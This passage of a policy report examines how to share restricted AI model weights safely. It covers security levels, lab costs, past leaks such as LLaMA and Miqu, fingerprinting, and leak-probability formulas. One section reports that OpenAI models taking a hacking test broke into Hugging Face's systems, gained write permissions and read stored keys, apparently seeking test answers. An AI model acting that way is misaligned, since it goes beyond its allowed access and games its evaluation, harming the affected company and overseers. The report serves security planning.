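| Holder | Likely level | Restricted weights it could reasonably hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary university laboratory | SL1, or below it | Click-through models, and identity-verified models whose leak would do little harm |
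| University secure enclave | About SL2 | Most identity-verified models, and vetted-researcher models that few skilled attackers would go out of their way to steal |
| National laboratory that does classified work | SL3, perhaps SL4 on an isolated network | The most dangerous models that a developer is willing to release at all |

National laboratories of this kind already have guards, screened staff and networks with no connection to the internet. They could still be poorly suited to some research, because foreign scientists and critics of the government may find it hard to get access.

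Terrier, the invented code model, belongs to the vetted-researcher tier, but an ordinary university enclave would not be secure enough for it. A criminal gang could make a lot of money with a model that finds unknown software flaws, so it might try hard to steal Terrier. Stopping such a gang takes SL3, and stopping an intelligence service takes SL4. The hub should send Terrier's weights only to national laboratories and the few enclaves that go well beyond the NIST standard. Other approved researchers would have to use the model through hosted access.

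### Where academic practice is weakest

University computing clusters are hard to secure because hundreds of people from different departments share them. One mistake in a folder's permissions can expose a model to all of them, and a stolen account lets an outsider log in and try to reach the model. In its comment to NIH, the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents university computing centres, said that the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 suit ordinary office systems but are difficult to apply to large clusters. It recommended using NIST's separate guidance for high-performance computers, SP 800-234.

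In May 2020, attackers used stolen login details to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries. The University of Edinburgh had to take ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, offline and replace every user's passwords and access keys. A laboratory that kept restricted weights on such a machine would have depended on every other user to protect their login details.

Even at some AI companies, researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A model of 756 gigabytes is awkward to carry around, but compressing Terrier's 120 billion weights to half a byte each would shrink them to about 60 gigabytes. Home computers can also give attackers a way in. RAND describes how a break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's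 personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

Laboratories also have high turnover. Doctoral students graduate, visitors stay for a term, and a professor may forget to close the accounts of people who have left. UK Biobank's data reached unregistered people through their colleagues' accounts, and the same could easily happen with weights. Accounts should expire every few months unless the professor renews them. Escorting visitors, as the NIST standard requires, is practical in a locked server room but not in an open-plan office where visiting researchers work for months.

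A laboratory that uses cloud storage has to protect its access keys, strings of characters that let software open the files without a person logging in. Researchers sometimes paste a key into their code to save time, then publish the code with a paper. Anyone who finds the key could download the weights from another country. Keys that expire within hours and work only from inside the enclave would prevent most of these leaks.

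Universities can also take months to notice a theft. In November 2018, an attacker used an email to a senior staff member to help break into the Australian National University's network, then copied personal records. The university discovered the theft in May 2019. A thief who had taken a restricted model could have shared it for six months before its developer found out.

Criminals may also attack a university without knowing that it holds a model. In June 2020, the University of California San Francisco paid about $1.14 million to a gang that had encrypted servers at its medical school. Such gangs often copy files before encrypting them, and the copied files could include model weights.

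### A budget for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants to study a restricted model for three years at a university that does not yet have an enclave. The model's files take up 756 gigabytes, about the same as GLM-5.3's. The enclave's price comes from a real quote that Tapert reported. The other figures are assumptions, and so is the idea that the quote excludes the other items.

| Item | First year | Each later year | Basis |
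|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | $180,000 | $80,000 | Tapert's quote |
| Dedicated server with eight AI chips | $350,000 | – | Assumption |
| Ten terabytes of encrypted storage | $10,000 | – | Assumption |
| Electricity and cooling | $15,000 | $15,000 | Assumption |
| Half of a security engineer's time | $90,000 | $90,000 | Assumption |
| Outside break-in test and audit | $40,000 | $40,000 | Assumption |
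| **Total** | **$685,000** | **$225,000** | |

The three years would cost about $1.1 million. The server needs eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each to hold the whole model and leave room for its calculations. That much memory is enough to run the model and fine-tune it lightly, but retraining all its weights would take several times as much.

The laboratory would need the server, storage and electricity to run any model of this size. The enclave, engineer and audits are needed only to protect the weights, and cost $730,000, about two-thirds of the total. If the enclave's running costs already include an engineer, the security cost falls to $460,000.

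A smaller model would save much less than its size suggests. Terrier would need only two or three of these chips if compressed to one byte per weight, but guarding it would cost at least as much. None of this would bring the laboratory up to SL3. If a security specialist costs $180,000 a year, RAND's minimum team of 24 would cost more than $4.3 million a year.

### Deletion and audits

When the project ends, the laboratory has to get rid of the model, which by then exists in many places. Fine-tuning software often saves the whole model at regular intervals, so a single experiment with 20 saved versions could leave 15 terabytes of weights behind. The university's backup system may have copied them too. The developer's agreement should say that all these derivatives count as restricted weights, and should require the holder to close the project in order:

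1. Make a list of every copy, including backups, compressed versions and fine-tuned models.
2. Close the accounts of everyone on the project and cancel their cloud keys.
3. Delete the files, then destroy the encryption keys, so that any encrypted copy the laboratory has missed becomes unreadable.
4. Have someone outside the laboratory search the university's storage for large files that resemble the weights.
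5. Send the developer a statement that an official of the university has signed.

Destroying the encryption keys is the most reliable step in deleting weights, but it works only if the laboratory encrypted them from the start. It doesn't remove an unencrypted copy on a student's external drive. Nobody can prove that no such copy exists, and about 700 institutions had not even confirmed that they had deleted UK Biobank's data.

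Deleting the weights also conflicts with good scientific practice, because journals and funders often expect researchers to keep the materials behind a paper. The developer could solve this by promising to keep the exact version of the model for a fixed number of years and letting other approved researchers check the results.

During the project, the developer should check the holder's claims, because a self-assessment is easy to get wrong. An auditor could compare the list of approved people with the accounts that have opened the files, look for copies outside the enclave, and hire testers to try to steal a dummy file of the same size. An annual visit would miss short-lived mistakes, so the enclave should also send its access logs to someone outside the laboratory. The agreement should require the university to report a suspected theft within a day, as NIH requires for its genetic data.

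### Whether only rich universities could take part

Several researchers told NIH that its security rules favour wealthy institutions. Lucina Uddin of the University of California Los Angeles wrote that scientists with fewer resources cannot easily meet them, and Tapert warned that research would shift to a few well-funded centres. The problem would be worse for AI models than for genetic data, since guarding one model could cost more than a small laboratory's whole budget. Universities outside the United States would also have to work with an American standard, although NIH accepts an equivalent international one, ISO/IEC 27001/27002, according to Terra's *Are you compliant with NIH’s updated Genomic Data Sharing policy?*.

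Another of the researchers' complaints came from Tapert, who argued that the NIST standard was too strict for health records without names because NIST wrote it for information with possible national security consequences. This complaint is less convincing for the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon, since they are much closer to that kind of information. The standard is more likely to be too weak for them than too strict.

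A hub could lower the cost by requiring an enclave only for models whose theft would do serious harm. Universities could share enclaves for those models. Tapert proposed that NIH run an enclave for everyone, or that one institution maintain it and give its collaborators secure access. Biologists already work this way on Terra, a cloud platform whose operators tell users that working there is enough to comply with NIH's rule.

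If 20 laboratories shared one facility that cost four times as much to protect as a single laboratory's enclave, each would pay about $146,000 for security over three years instead of $730,000. That is still a lot for a small university, so developers or governments would probably have to pay for some of the places. A shared facility would be a more attractive target than any one laboratory, but it could afford better guards, and the developer would send out one copy of the weights instead of 20.

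## What has happened to restricted weights so far

Three well-known models leaked after their developers had given the weights only to approved outsiders: Stable Diffusion in 2022, LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model called Miqu in 2024. The first two leaked within about a week. There is no sign that any of the developers inspected how recipients stored the files.

### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion makes images from written descriptions. Its developer, Stability AI, released the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August, according to the French magazine ActuIA. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) says there were just over a thousand researchers. Hugging Face stored the files and served them to people with access, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

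A copy of Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before the public release. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, a week after researchers got access, describes how users of the anonymous message board 4chan used the model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Nobody appears to have established who leaked the files or how.

The leak gave those users a head start of about five days. After that, anyone could download the model and switch off its filter for offensive images. Stability AI had told the researchers that a public release was coming soon, so they had little reason to keep the files secret.

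### LLaMA

LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered it on 24 February 2023 to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who agreed to a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* adds that Meta approved researchers case by case. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan.

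Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts as shawwn, gave the most detailed account of what happened next. Presser began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the personal download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, so Presser got the models from Meta's server within about half an hour and announced it on Twitter.

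Meta shut off the link within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a copy on a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads.

Meta had checked the applicants but not who used their download links. If the link had required a login or expired after one download, Presser could not have used it, although the torrent would still have spread.

The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model that the public could download at the time, according to CyberScoop. In June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that criminals could use it for fraud, malware and harassment. They cited milder misuse that had already happened, in which people used the model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, a number Meta does not appear to have published.

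Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in the worst possible position, because it was still fairly closed to the public but any malicious person could get it. Researchers who respected the licence were still waiting for approval.

Meta said it would not give up open research, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2023 the company released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

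### Miqu

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a compressed language model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2. He said an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

Mistral had shared the model with a few selected customers. The company finished the main training in September 2023, so the leak came at most about four months after the first customer received a copy.

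Mistral did not try to suppress the model. Mensch left a comment on its Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader credit the company. Other users converted the compressed files into a format they could fine-tune, and merged the model with others.

The customer presumably had a contract with Mistral and a business relationship to lose, but neither stopped one of its employees.

### Cases since Miqu

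In July 2024, a download link for Llama 3.1 405B circulated on Reddit and 4chan a day before Meta published the weights. The leak did little harm because the model was about to become public anyway.

No leak of restricted weights from an approved holder appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The closest case involved hosted access. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model since the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

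According to Bloomberg, the group was not using Mythos for cyberattacks. The group still had access when the story appeared, so Anthropic had failed to notice or stop the use for about two weeks. But nothing in the story suggests that the group had the weights.

### Weights that seem to have stayed contained

Leaks make news and uneventful projects don't, so a list of leaks alone would make restricted access look worse than it is.

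The best example of containment dates back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. It shared the weights with research partners, including Cornell University and three other institutions it named in August, and published them in November. No leak became known before then. However, two graduates of Brown University trained a similar model and released it that August, so there was soon less reason to steal the original.

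ESM3, the protein model whose developers left viral proteins out of its training data, is weaker evidence. EvolutionaryScale published the smallest version in 2024 and offered the full one, with 98 billion weights, through hosted access. The full model does not seem to have leaked, but there is no public evidence that outside researchers ever received a copy. The case is therefore evidence only of how well a company can guard its own model.

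AlphaFold 3 could provide much better evidence, because Google DeepMind has been sending the model's weights to approved academics since November 2024. But the company does not appear to have published how many people have them or how many leaks it has found.

| Model | Outside holders | Time until a known leak | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | At least four research institutions | No known leak in the months before publication | – | OpenAI published the weights |
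| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Just over 1,000 researchers | A week or less | Unknown; 4chan users had a copy | Deepfakes of celebrities; public release days later |
| LLaMA (2023) | Approved researchers, number unpublished | One week | BitTorrent link on 4chan | Takedown notices, but copies kept spreading |
| Miqu (2024) | A few business customers | Four months at most | A customer's employee | Mistral asked for credit |
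| ESM3, full version (2024) | None known | No known leak | – | Hosted access continued |

### How far the record applies to vetted laboratories

The leaks are strong evidence against sending the files to a large number of people who have filled in a form and trusting them to follow the licence. A developer that does this should assume that the model will be public within days. An annual audit would not help, since Stable Diffusion and LLaMA were both on 4chan before a first audit could have been arranged.

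There is hardly any evidence about small groups of laboratories that keep weights in audited enclaves. GPT-2's partners are the closest match in size, but they held the model for only a few months, and its files were small and not especially dangerous. One project without a known leak is not enough to conclude that the next would be safe. The Miqu leak shows that a small group can leak weights too, though Mistral's customers were businesses trying out a product, and there is no indication that anyone audited them.

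The motives in these cases may also be unusual, because the people who spread the leaked models seem mostly to have been enthusiasts who thought everyone should have them. Presser expected LLaMA's benefits to outweigh its harms by at least ten to one. A scientist who believed a leaked model could help someone start a pandemic would probably be more careful with it. But such a model would attract criminals and intelligence services, who had little reason to steal LLaMA.

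Every known leak was discovered because someone posted the files or a link where strangers could find them. An intelligence service that copied a model from a university server would gain nothing by announcing it, so "no known leak" means only that nobody has found a copy in public. The record probably overstates how often restricted weights end up on the internet, because it leaves out uneventful projects, and understates how often someone steals them in secret.

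### What takedown notices achieved

After LLaMA leaked, users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a notice through a contractor, claiming copyright in LLaMA and naming one repository, Presser's llama-dl (Meta, 2023). GitHub removed that repository and other users' copies of it, 403 in all.

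The repository held a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Removing it closed one route to the weights but left the files where they were, and people could still use the torrent.

Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, citing Business Insider, reports that the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub then restored the directions, and Meta does not seem to have taken further legal action. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the content unless the copyright owner has sued.

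Copyright is an uncertain basis for these requests because US law protects only work with a human author, and a court might decide that numbers calculated by a training algorithm don't have one. The developer could instead sue whoever broke the access agreement, but strangers who downloaded the files never signed it.

Meta's quickest success was closing its own download link, which it could do without anyone's permission. Even that bought only 90 minutes.

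Takedowns mainly hinder casual users, but a developer could speed them up by agreeing on emergency contacts with the main hubs, keeping hashes of its files ready to share, and deciding in advance whether it would sue within the two weeks GitHub allows.

### Tracing a leak to its source

The simplest way to make a leaked copy traceable is to put an identifier in the file, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3, but converting the weights to another format may remove the identifier.

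A mark in the weights themselves is harder to lose. The developer can slightly raise or lower a secret selection of weights in a different pattern for each holder, then look for the pattern in a leaked file. It can also train each copy to give odd answers to a few secret questions. The second method works even if the thief only lets people chat with the stolen model, because the developer can ask it those questions in a chat.

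Suppose each copy of Terrier, the invented code model, had its own 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer to each. Fine-tuning might erase 15 of the answers. The other five would still identify the copy's holder almost beyond doubt, because an unrelated model would very rarely get even two right.

Tests of this approach have given mixed results. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues trained 24,576 secret questions and answers into Llama 3.1 8B without making the model noticeably worse, and the marks persisted through ordinary fine-tuning. They chose answers that were already plausible but unlikely outputs for the model, so learning them was less disruptive.

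Later that year, Nasery and other colleagues published *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, in which they attacked ten recent marking methods as a thief trying to avoid detection would. They defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. Current marks may therefore survive someone who fine-tunes a leaked model for their own purposes, but a developer should not expect them to survive a skilled person trying to remove them.

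Two dishonest holders could also compare their copies. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would reveal where they differ, and averaging the two would weaken both marks. The developer can design marks that resist this, but doing so becomes harder as more holders cooperate.

Real leaks have not properly tested marking. Mensch said that the leaked copy of Miqu carried a watermark, and Mistral knew that a customer's employee had leaked it, but Mensch did not say whether the company learned this from the watermark. No watermark was needed to identify LLaMA's leaker, who left a personal download link in the torrent. Presser thought that Meta could look the link up in its records. If Meta did so, it has not publicly named anyone.

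Marking each copy of the weights differently may be most useful as a deterrent, before any leak. If the developer has told every holder that the copies differ, an enthusiast at an approved laboratory might hesitate to upload a file, knowing they could lose their job. A mark would not deter an outside thief, because it would lead to the laboratory they stole from.

### The hub as a single point of failure

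Weights can also leak from the systems that store them. In October 2022, someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells hosted access to writing and image models. Its image model soon appeared on BitTorrent, although the company had never given the weights to outsiders. A hub that stores many restricted models could have all of them stolen in one such break-in, however well it had vetted the people it gave access to.

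The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face does not seem to have exposed restricted weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. A later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), stated that five datasets were the only customer content accessed and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. That statement presumably covers gated models, but Hugging Face did not report on gated or private repositories separately.

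The intruders were OpenAI models taking a hacking test, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers, which partly explains the outcome. They still got far enough to worry anyone storing restricted weights there. According to Dubach's summary of the findings, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they reached production systems, obtained write permissions and read a file of 136 keys, though the company's controls blocked 84 other attempts to get at stored keys. Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying from its databases, but Dubach cautions that this finding covers only the logs it reviewed and doesn't prove that nothing else left.

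The intruders were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Terrier's files would take up 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief could download them in 18 minutes at the speed Presser got from Meta's server.

The break-in began with a malicious dataset that ran code on the machines that process users' uploads. A hub should therefore keep restricted weights on separate systems that never handle strangers' files. It could also store each restricted model encrypted and leave the key with the developer, who would send it only to approved holders. Someone who broke into the hub would then also have to break into the developer's or a holder's systems to read the files.

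## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of holders

Each additional holder of restricted weights is another possible source of a leak. With a few assumptions, a developer can estimate how quickly the risk grows and how many copies it can send out before the risk becomes too high.

### The basic formula

Suppose each holder has the same chance *q* of leaking the weights in a year, and that a leak by one holder makes a leak by another neither more nor less likely. One holder gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − *q*. Two holders both do so with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, and *n* holders with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

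1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is 1% for 10 holders, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Extra years raise the chance in the same way as extra holders. If 100 holders keep the weights for three years, that makes 300 holder-years, and the chance of a leak is 26%.

When the result is small, multiplying *n* by *q* gives nearly the same answer. The product is also an upper limit, because the chance of at least one leak can't exceed the sum of the holders' individual chances, even if their leaks have a common cause.

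The formula gives the chance of at least one leak because a second leak of the same model adds little harm once the first copy is circulating. The first leak may do more harm than a deliberate release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stolen weights could lack any of the precautions that developers take before publishing a model.

The same formula appears in a dispute about whether dangerous viruses will escape from laboratories. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) uses US records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

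### Where the formula misleads

A fault at the hub can expose the weights even if every holder is careful. If such a shared cause has a yearly probability *c*, the chance of a leak becomes:

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *c* at 1% and *q* at 0.1%, shared causes double the risk for 10 holders from 1% to 2%, but raise it for 100 holders only from 9.5% to 10.4%. They therefore matter most in small schemes, and reducing the number of holders cannot bring the risk below *c*.

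NIH's list of violations at dbGaP, its genetic database, includes a case in which a scientist uploaded restricted human DNA data to a public database. The NIH software filter that should have blocked the upload was inactive. Databases in Europe and Japan then had to remove the data too.

Holders may also share a weakness, such as a flaw in the software they all use to run the model. Suppose each of 100 holders has a 0.1% chance of a leak, but that chance comes entirely from one flaw that would expose every copy. The total risk is then 0.1%, rather than the 9.5% it would be if the holders' risks were independent. A developer should add *c* only for risks that it has not already included in *q*.

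Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights, and one careless holder can account for most of the risk. If 49 laboratories each have a yearly leak rate of 0.1% and one more has a rate of 10%, the chance of a leak in a given year is 14.3%. Without the careless laboratory, it would be 4.8%.

Counting only institutions leaves out much of the risk. Suppose 50 universities each let 20 people use the weights and store them on three machines. If each person has a 0.01% chance of leaking the weights in a year and each machine has a 0.1% chance of a break-in, each university's *q* is about 0.5%, and the total risk is 22%. Counting only the 50 professors who signed the forms would give 0.5%. Even 20 people per university may be an undercount, since some people got access to UK Biobank's data by borrowing a colleague's account.

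Former holders count too, unless the developer is confident that they deleted their copies. If a hub replaces all 50 of its holders every year and none of them deletes their copy, there will be 150 copies by the third year. At a *q* of 0.1%, the three-year risk is 26%, compared with 14% if only the current holders had copies.

### When nobody knows the leak rate

Suppose *q* is either 0.01% or 1%, with equal probability, and is the same for every holder. With 100 holders, the chance of a leak is 1% in the first case and 63% in the second, so the overall chance is 32%. Putting the average *q*, 0.505%, into the formula would give 40%. This overstates the risk because increasing *q* adds less to the chance of a leak when that chance is already high.

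A single figure of 32% also hides how different the two cases are. A year without a leak would help tell them apart, because one is much more likely if *q* is low. The probability that *q* is 1% would fall from 50% to 27%, and the expected risk for the second year would be about 18%. This works only if the developer would have noticed a leak, because an undetected theft would make the scheme look safer than it was.

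The virus dispute shows how much the choice of records can affect the estimated risk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) estimated the chance of at least one release into the community from 14 research groups working for five years. The estimate was 16% to 21% based on data from the government programme that regulates dangerous pathogens, and 68% to 87% based on incident reports to NIH. If the formula above applies, the yearly rates behind these results are about 0.3% and 2% per group.

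### Estimating the rate from a record

The simplest estimate of *q* is the number of leaks divided by the number of holder-years. If there have been no leaks, this gives zero, which is too optimistic. Statisticians then use the rule of three, which says that after *N* holder-years without a leak, *q* is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. If *q* were higher than that, the probability of seeing no leaks, (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, would be less than about 5%.

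Two years without a leak at 50 laboratories would therefore show only that *q* was probably below 3%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take 3,000 holder-years without a leak, such as 100 holders for 30 years. If *q* were just below 0.1%, the scheme would have about a 5% chance of getting that far without a leak.

A record with no incidents only sets an upper limit on their rate. The virologist Ron Fouchier (2015) noted in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that none of the infections in the US records involved viruses, and he put the rate for viruses at less than 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 3 in 2,044. The true limit is probably higher still, because many of those laboratories may not have worked with viruses.

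The records for AI weights are far smaller. At least four institutions held the largest GPT-2 model for about three months before its publication. That is roughly one holder-year, which is consistent with almost any leak rate. Just over 1,000 researchers had Stable Diffusion for up to a week before it leaked, or about 20 holder-years. If one of them was responsible, the estimate is 5% per holder per year, but a single leak is consistent with rates from about 0.1% to 28%. Using this case also biases the estimate upwards, since it is well known largely because it leaked.

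The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so it evidently did not count the NovelAI break-in. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a leak before estimating *q*.

An estimate of the leak rate from past violations also depends on whether they are divided by requests or by investigators. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* reports 27 violations among nearly 21,000 approved requests from more than 3,300 investigators, or about 0.13% per request and 0.8% per investigator. Neither figure is a yearly leak rate, because the report's count doesn't include how long each investigator kept the data, and many of the violations in NIH's later list exposed nothing to outsiders.

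With so few leaks to count, a developer could estimate *q* from near misses, which should be more common. Suppose audits find that each year one laboratory in ten leaves a copy where outsiders could reach it, and tests suggest that outsiders find one in 20 such copies. These rates imply a *q* of 0.5% from that cause alone.

Multiplying probabilities like this is dangerous unless someone has measured them. Fouchier started from the low rate for viruses and assumed that his laboratory's equipment and training reduced it at least tenfold. He then allowed for vaccination and antiviral drugs, and concluded that his ten-person laboratory would have an infection less than once in a million years.

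Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, replied that this figure was much too low and hard to interpret. At Fouchier's rate, the chance of an infection over a million years would be 63%. Klotz also calculated that the chance of at least one escape from 30 laboratories in ten years was 0.03% if they were all as safe as Fouchier believed his to be, and 45% at the rate in the US records.

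Official estimates can shift just as much. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the risk of a release from a planned animal disease laboratory at about 70% over 50 years, then lowered it to 0.11%, according to Klotz and Sylvester. A National Research Council committee criticised the new figure for optimistic assumptions about human error and for mishandling failures that depend on one another. A developer could also mishandle such failures by assuming that encryption, staff screening and training each cut the risk tenfold, when one dishonest administrator could perhaps get around all three.

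### Research on how long secrets last

Nobody appears to have measured how leaks of AI weights increase with the number of holders. The closest research is on conspiracies. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) examines whether thousands of people could keep a hoax secret. In its model, each person who knows the secret has a small chance each year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident, and a single exposure ends the secrecy.

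Grimes estimated this chance from three scandals: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal came out, and worked backwards from there.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance per person |
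|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the highest, the limit would be about 42 people.

In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), the reader nmrqip pointed out that some of Grimes's curves fell over time, which would mean that an exposed conspiracy could become secret again. The curves fell when the group shrank, because the formula assumed that the group had always been its current size. Grimes corrected the error in *Correction* (2016) and kept the conclusions, which had assumed groups of constant size. For the same reason, a hub whose number of holders changes has to add up the risk year by year.

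Even for a constant group, Grimes's formula gives a lower chance of a leak than the basic one, because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. For 1,000 holders with a *q* of 0.1%, it gives 47% instead of 63%. For 10 holders, the difference is negligible.

The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes counted the NSA's whole workforce, although perhaps only hundreds of people or fewer knew about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the estimated rate for each would be 100 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that all three secrets Grimes used came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, and leaving them out makes the rate look too high. These two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell whether it is too high or too low. Chris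 Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied to critics that three estimates were better than none.

Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these scandals had discovered the wrongdoing through their work and were not conspirators. Hagen accepts that they were still insiders, but argues that the number of people who could find out may have little to do with an institution's size. For model weights, the relevant number is how many people could reach the files, including anyone the developer had not approved.

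Ross (2022) notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need to recruit. Under the formula, a hub with a handful of holders could likewise avoid a leak, but evidence from large groups is little help in estimating how often it would.

Grimes's follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states explicitly that the model is "memoryless", meaning the risk does not depend on how long the secret has lasted. This is doubtful for weights, because Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked within about a week, when interest was high, and people have less reason to steal a model once an equally good one is public. A developer might therefore assume a higher *q* for the first few months.

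The useful part of Grimes's model is that risk grows with the number of people involved. His rates should not be applied to weights, because conspirators who talk may incriminate themselves, while someone who leaks a model may expect strangers to thank them.

### What deterrence and tracing change

Marking each copy and threatening penalties can lower *q*, mainly by deterring people who would leak on purpose. Suppose a *q* of 0.1% consists of 0.04% from deliberate leaks, 0.03% from accidents and 0.03% from outside thieves. If marking the copies halved the deliberate leaks, *q* would fall to 0.08%, and the yearly risk for 100 holders would fall from 9.5% to 7.7%. This reduction is worth having if marking costs little, but it would not make a large scheme safe.

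The risk of being identified will not deter everyone. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that only four whistleblowers were known to have sought anonymity, although speaking out harmed the careers of about half the group. Releasing a model is different from reporting wrongdoing, and the study could not include people who stayed silent out of fear. But it suggests that someone who feels morally obliged to release a model may accept being identified.

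Tracing a leak lowers the risk for the next model more than for the leaked one. It can show the developer which holder to exclude from future models and which weakness to fix, but it does not bring the weights back. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that finding the source becomes harder as more people gain access.

Penalties can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. One dbGaP user noticed that they had done research outside their approved project and told NIH, which suspended their access for three months. Several users with similar violations got the same penalty, and NIH's list has no record of them reporting themselves. A hub that wants to hear about exposed weights within hours should treat people who report their own accidents more leniently.

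### Setting a cap on holders

To set a cap, the developer chooses the total risk *r* that it will tolerate and the number of years *Y* for which it plans to restrict the model. The largest acceptable number of holders is then:

*n* = ln(1 − *r*) ÷ (*Y* × ln(1 − *q*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the developer rounds the answer down. For small risks, *r* ÷ (*q* × *Y*) is a close enough approximation. The table shows how quickly the cap shrinks.

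| Yearly leak rate per holder | 5% risk over one year | 5% risk over three years | 5% over three years, with a shared cause of 0.5% a year | 1% risk over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 512 | 170 | 120 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tolerated risk should depend on how much harm a leak would do and how valuable the research is. A 5% risk might be acceptable for a model that would mostly help people write spam, but not for one that could contribute to mass deaths. The period depends on how long the restriction will remain useful. A developer that isn't sure should use the longer period, because it cannot count on getting the copies back.

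Halving *q* roughly doubles the cap on holders, so a hub can choose between a few more holders and better security for each. Sharing an enclave also helps, but less than it seems, because 20 laboratories that use one enclave have one set of machines to protect instead of 20 and still have just as many people who might leak the weights.

Suppose the hub plans to restrict Terrier, the invented code model, for one year and will accept a 5% risk of a leak. It estimates a 0.5% chance of a leak from the shared cause and thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Under these assumptions, Terrier can have up to eight holders, which gives a total risk of 4.7%.

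A year without a leak would give the hub little reason to approve more laboratories for a second year. Eight holder-years without a leak are almost as likely at either rate, so they would lower the probability that *q* is 1% only from 50% to 48%. The hub would learn much more from break-in tests and audits, and good results could justify a higher cap.

The hub could not send Terrier to most of its 50,000 expected applicants and keep the yearly risk of a leak below 5%, even with any realistic improvement in security. With that many copies, each holder's yearly chance of a leak would have to be about one in a million, even if leaks had no shared cause.

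## Research access without handing over a copy

If only eight holders can have copies of Terrier, the invented code model, most people with good reasons to study it will have to use weights that stay on a host's computers. A host can support a lot of research this way if it offers more than a chat window.

### What outside researchers need

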